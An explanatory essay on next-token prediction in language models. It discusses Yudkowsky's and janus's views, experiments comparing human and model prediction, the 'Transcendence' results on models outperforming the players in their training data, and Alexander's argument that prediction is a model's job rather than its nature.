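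Predicting text is often harder than writing it. Besides products of large primes, Yudkowsky gives the example of a scientific paper's results section, which reports what happened in an experiment. Predicting that section from the introduction may take more insight than running the experiment did. He also cites news stories, which report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

Even nonsense is hard to predict. A person can make up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort. A mind that had read everything this person ever posted might give "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for someone who guesses five letters at random. Yudkowsky concludes that such a mind could convincingly play this person while being far more intelligent.

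He then makes the stronger claims that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" and that it would therefore be surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do.

Critics in the comments on Yudkowsky's post objected to his comparison between predicting text and being human. They argued that predicting what the eyes and ears will sense is part of what human brains do, and that doing it perfectly would be as unlimited a task as predicting all text perfectly. Yudkowsky's claim compares near-perfect text prediction with ordinary performance at being human, so text prediction naturally seems harder. Another critic noted that if the aim is to show that models think differently, their task needs to be different but not necessarily harder.

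The objection is right about the wording, but the main point still holds. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who say that imitating human text can't make a system smarter than the humans. His answer only requires that a predictor with human ability could still reduce its loss. No predictor can get its loss below the entropy of human text, but one with human ability would still be far above that limit. *Quick thoughts on language models* adds that the examples concern the limit of performance, and that scaling up current methods may not come anywhere near it.

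### Simulators

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, describes the model differently, comparing it to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how any situation develops, whether it contains a rock or a chess master, but they are neither the rock nor the chess master. Similarly, a base model determines how a text develops, and the text may contain a romance novelist or Darth Vader. If we ask whether the model is clever or honest, we may really be asking about a character in the text.

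Yudkowsky argues that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. But a model can be both a predictor and a simulator, because "predictor" describes what training rewards and "simulator" describes what happens when we sample from the trained model. Janus also agrees with Yudkowsky that what a model can learn isn't limited by the ability of the most capable writer in its training data.

They differ over where the difficulty lies. If a model were mainly an all-purpose impersonator, working out whom to impersonate might be a small extra task. Yudkowsky thinks that working out who is talking, precisely enough to expect "mongo", is harder than talking like them. Which is harder could depend on the text, since it is easy to identify a well-known author from a page of prose but not to identify a writer from three invented words.

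### How well do people predict text?

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people do the models' training task. In one game, 60 people guessed the most likely next token in passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. The seven people who made over 500 guesses all scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

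Players had to guess tokens, which are sometimes odd fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because fragments confuse people or because this count excluded many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to every possible next token, so a second game measured players' probabilities instead of their single guesses. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so each of 54 players saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues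 estimated that the players' log loss was worse than GPT-2 small's.

This second result is less certain because some players found the scoring hard to understand, and log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. A player who says 99% and is right nine times in ten has an average loss of 0.68 bits, while a player with the same knowledge who says 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits.

People in 2022 wrote far more coherently than GPT-2 but were worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones and is rewarded for noticing features that no reader cares about. So superhuman prediction is poor evidence of human-level writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, add that a model could predict text better than people because it has stored more general knowledge,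 and still be bad at planning.

Predicting human text well also doesn't make a model a good account of how people process language. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse models of how people read. They argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than readers can. For example, a reader might slow down at an obscure name that the model expected.

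### Beating the players in the data

If predicting people takes more than human ability, we might expect a model's own output to be better than its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that under simple assumptions, it won't be if we sample from a perfect predictor unchanged. Suppose that $k$ players contribute equally to the data and all face the same positions, and that player $i$ earns an average reward $R_i$. A perfect predictor plays like one of them chosen at random, so its average reward is

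$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

An average can't exceed the best score in it. Doing better requires changing the probabilities, for example by lowering the temperature.

Suppose three chess specialists each know one phase of the game (openings, middlegames or endgames), and positions from each phase are equally common. In every position, one of ten legal moves is good. Each specialist always finds it in their own phase and moves at random elsewhere, so each plays the good move 40% of the time overall. A perfect predictor of the three gives the good move a probability of 40% in every position and each bad move about 6.7%. If its moves are sampled from these probabilities unchanged, it plays no better than a single specialist. At temperature 1/2 it plays the good move 80% of the time, and at temperature 0 it always does. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which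 favors the good move because the specialists' random choices are spread across all ten moves.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games from Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games by players rated no higher than a chosen limit. The models never received the rules or a view of the board. Close to temperature 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. For the model with the 1000 limit, the improvement came mostly from a few positions where ordinary sampling would sometimes have produced a blunder.

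A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. In positions common enough to measure, the moves in that dataset did vary less, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. The reasoning is sound, though, because if two of the three specialists make the same mistake, it becomes the most likely move, and at temperature 0 the model makes it every time.

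Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could. A model that outplays the people in its data by removing their errors also no longer imitates them perfectly.

Their theorem assumes that every player faces every position, but most writers produce only some kinds of document. Doctors write most medical articles, and lawyers write most contracts. A perfect predictor would continue each kind of document as its usual writers would, so even at temperature 1 it would have a wider range than any one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In its experiments with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

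### Why a perfect predictor makes ordinary mistakes

Suppose 30% of people who write about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon say it is. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 will also say so 30% of the time. If it always gave the right answer, it would have a higher loss, and a judge who collected enough answers could tell it apart from human writers.

The information a predictor needs to reproduce a mistake depends on the mistake. For the Great Wall, it needs only an estimate of how common the belief is. The wrong sum in Turing's example comes from forgetting to carry from the tens column. To give that kind of answer the right probability for any pair of numbers, a predictor must be able to add both with and without the carry. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who makes the errors that the person she is playing would make, which doesn't show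 that she is as error-prone as that person.

A perfect predictor's ordinary output may therefore understate what it can do. Changing the prompt can bring out some of the hidden ability, because the prompt is evidence about who is writing. Janus describes a user who got a poor answer from a model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a better one. This method has limits, because the people who wrote about super-smart machines were imagining them.

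### A job or a species?

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) argues that people who dismiss language models as "just next-token predictors", as many do, confuse how a system came to be with how it works. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Within a lifetime, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Having learned it, the child simply adds, and Alexander argues that a model trained on text can do so too.

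He supports this with research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line and compare that count with the line width. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and makes the comparison by rotating one curve against another. Training for prediction had produced a way of measuring and comparing lengths.

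The argument is a good objection to the claim that language models "just" predict the next token. It doesn't show that they think, because Block's machine could have the same job. The line-break research is more relevant to Block's question because it examines the processing itself and finds a calculation rather than a stored list. However, it covers one small task, and Block says only that intelligence needs some "richness" of processing, a quality he admits he can't define. The comparison with brains also relies on predictive coding, and Alexander calls the match close but not exact.

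The best evidence against Alexander's view comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task, which predates his essay. Ordinary next-token training taught models a copying shortcut instead of how to search for the goal. The training objective shaped what the models learned and made them worse at planning. Alexander allows for such differences, which he attributes to the particular prediction tasks that people and models learn from. He denies only that these differences show that people really think while models merely predict.
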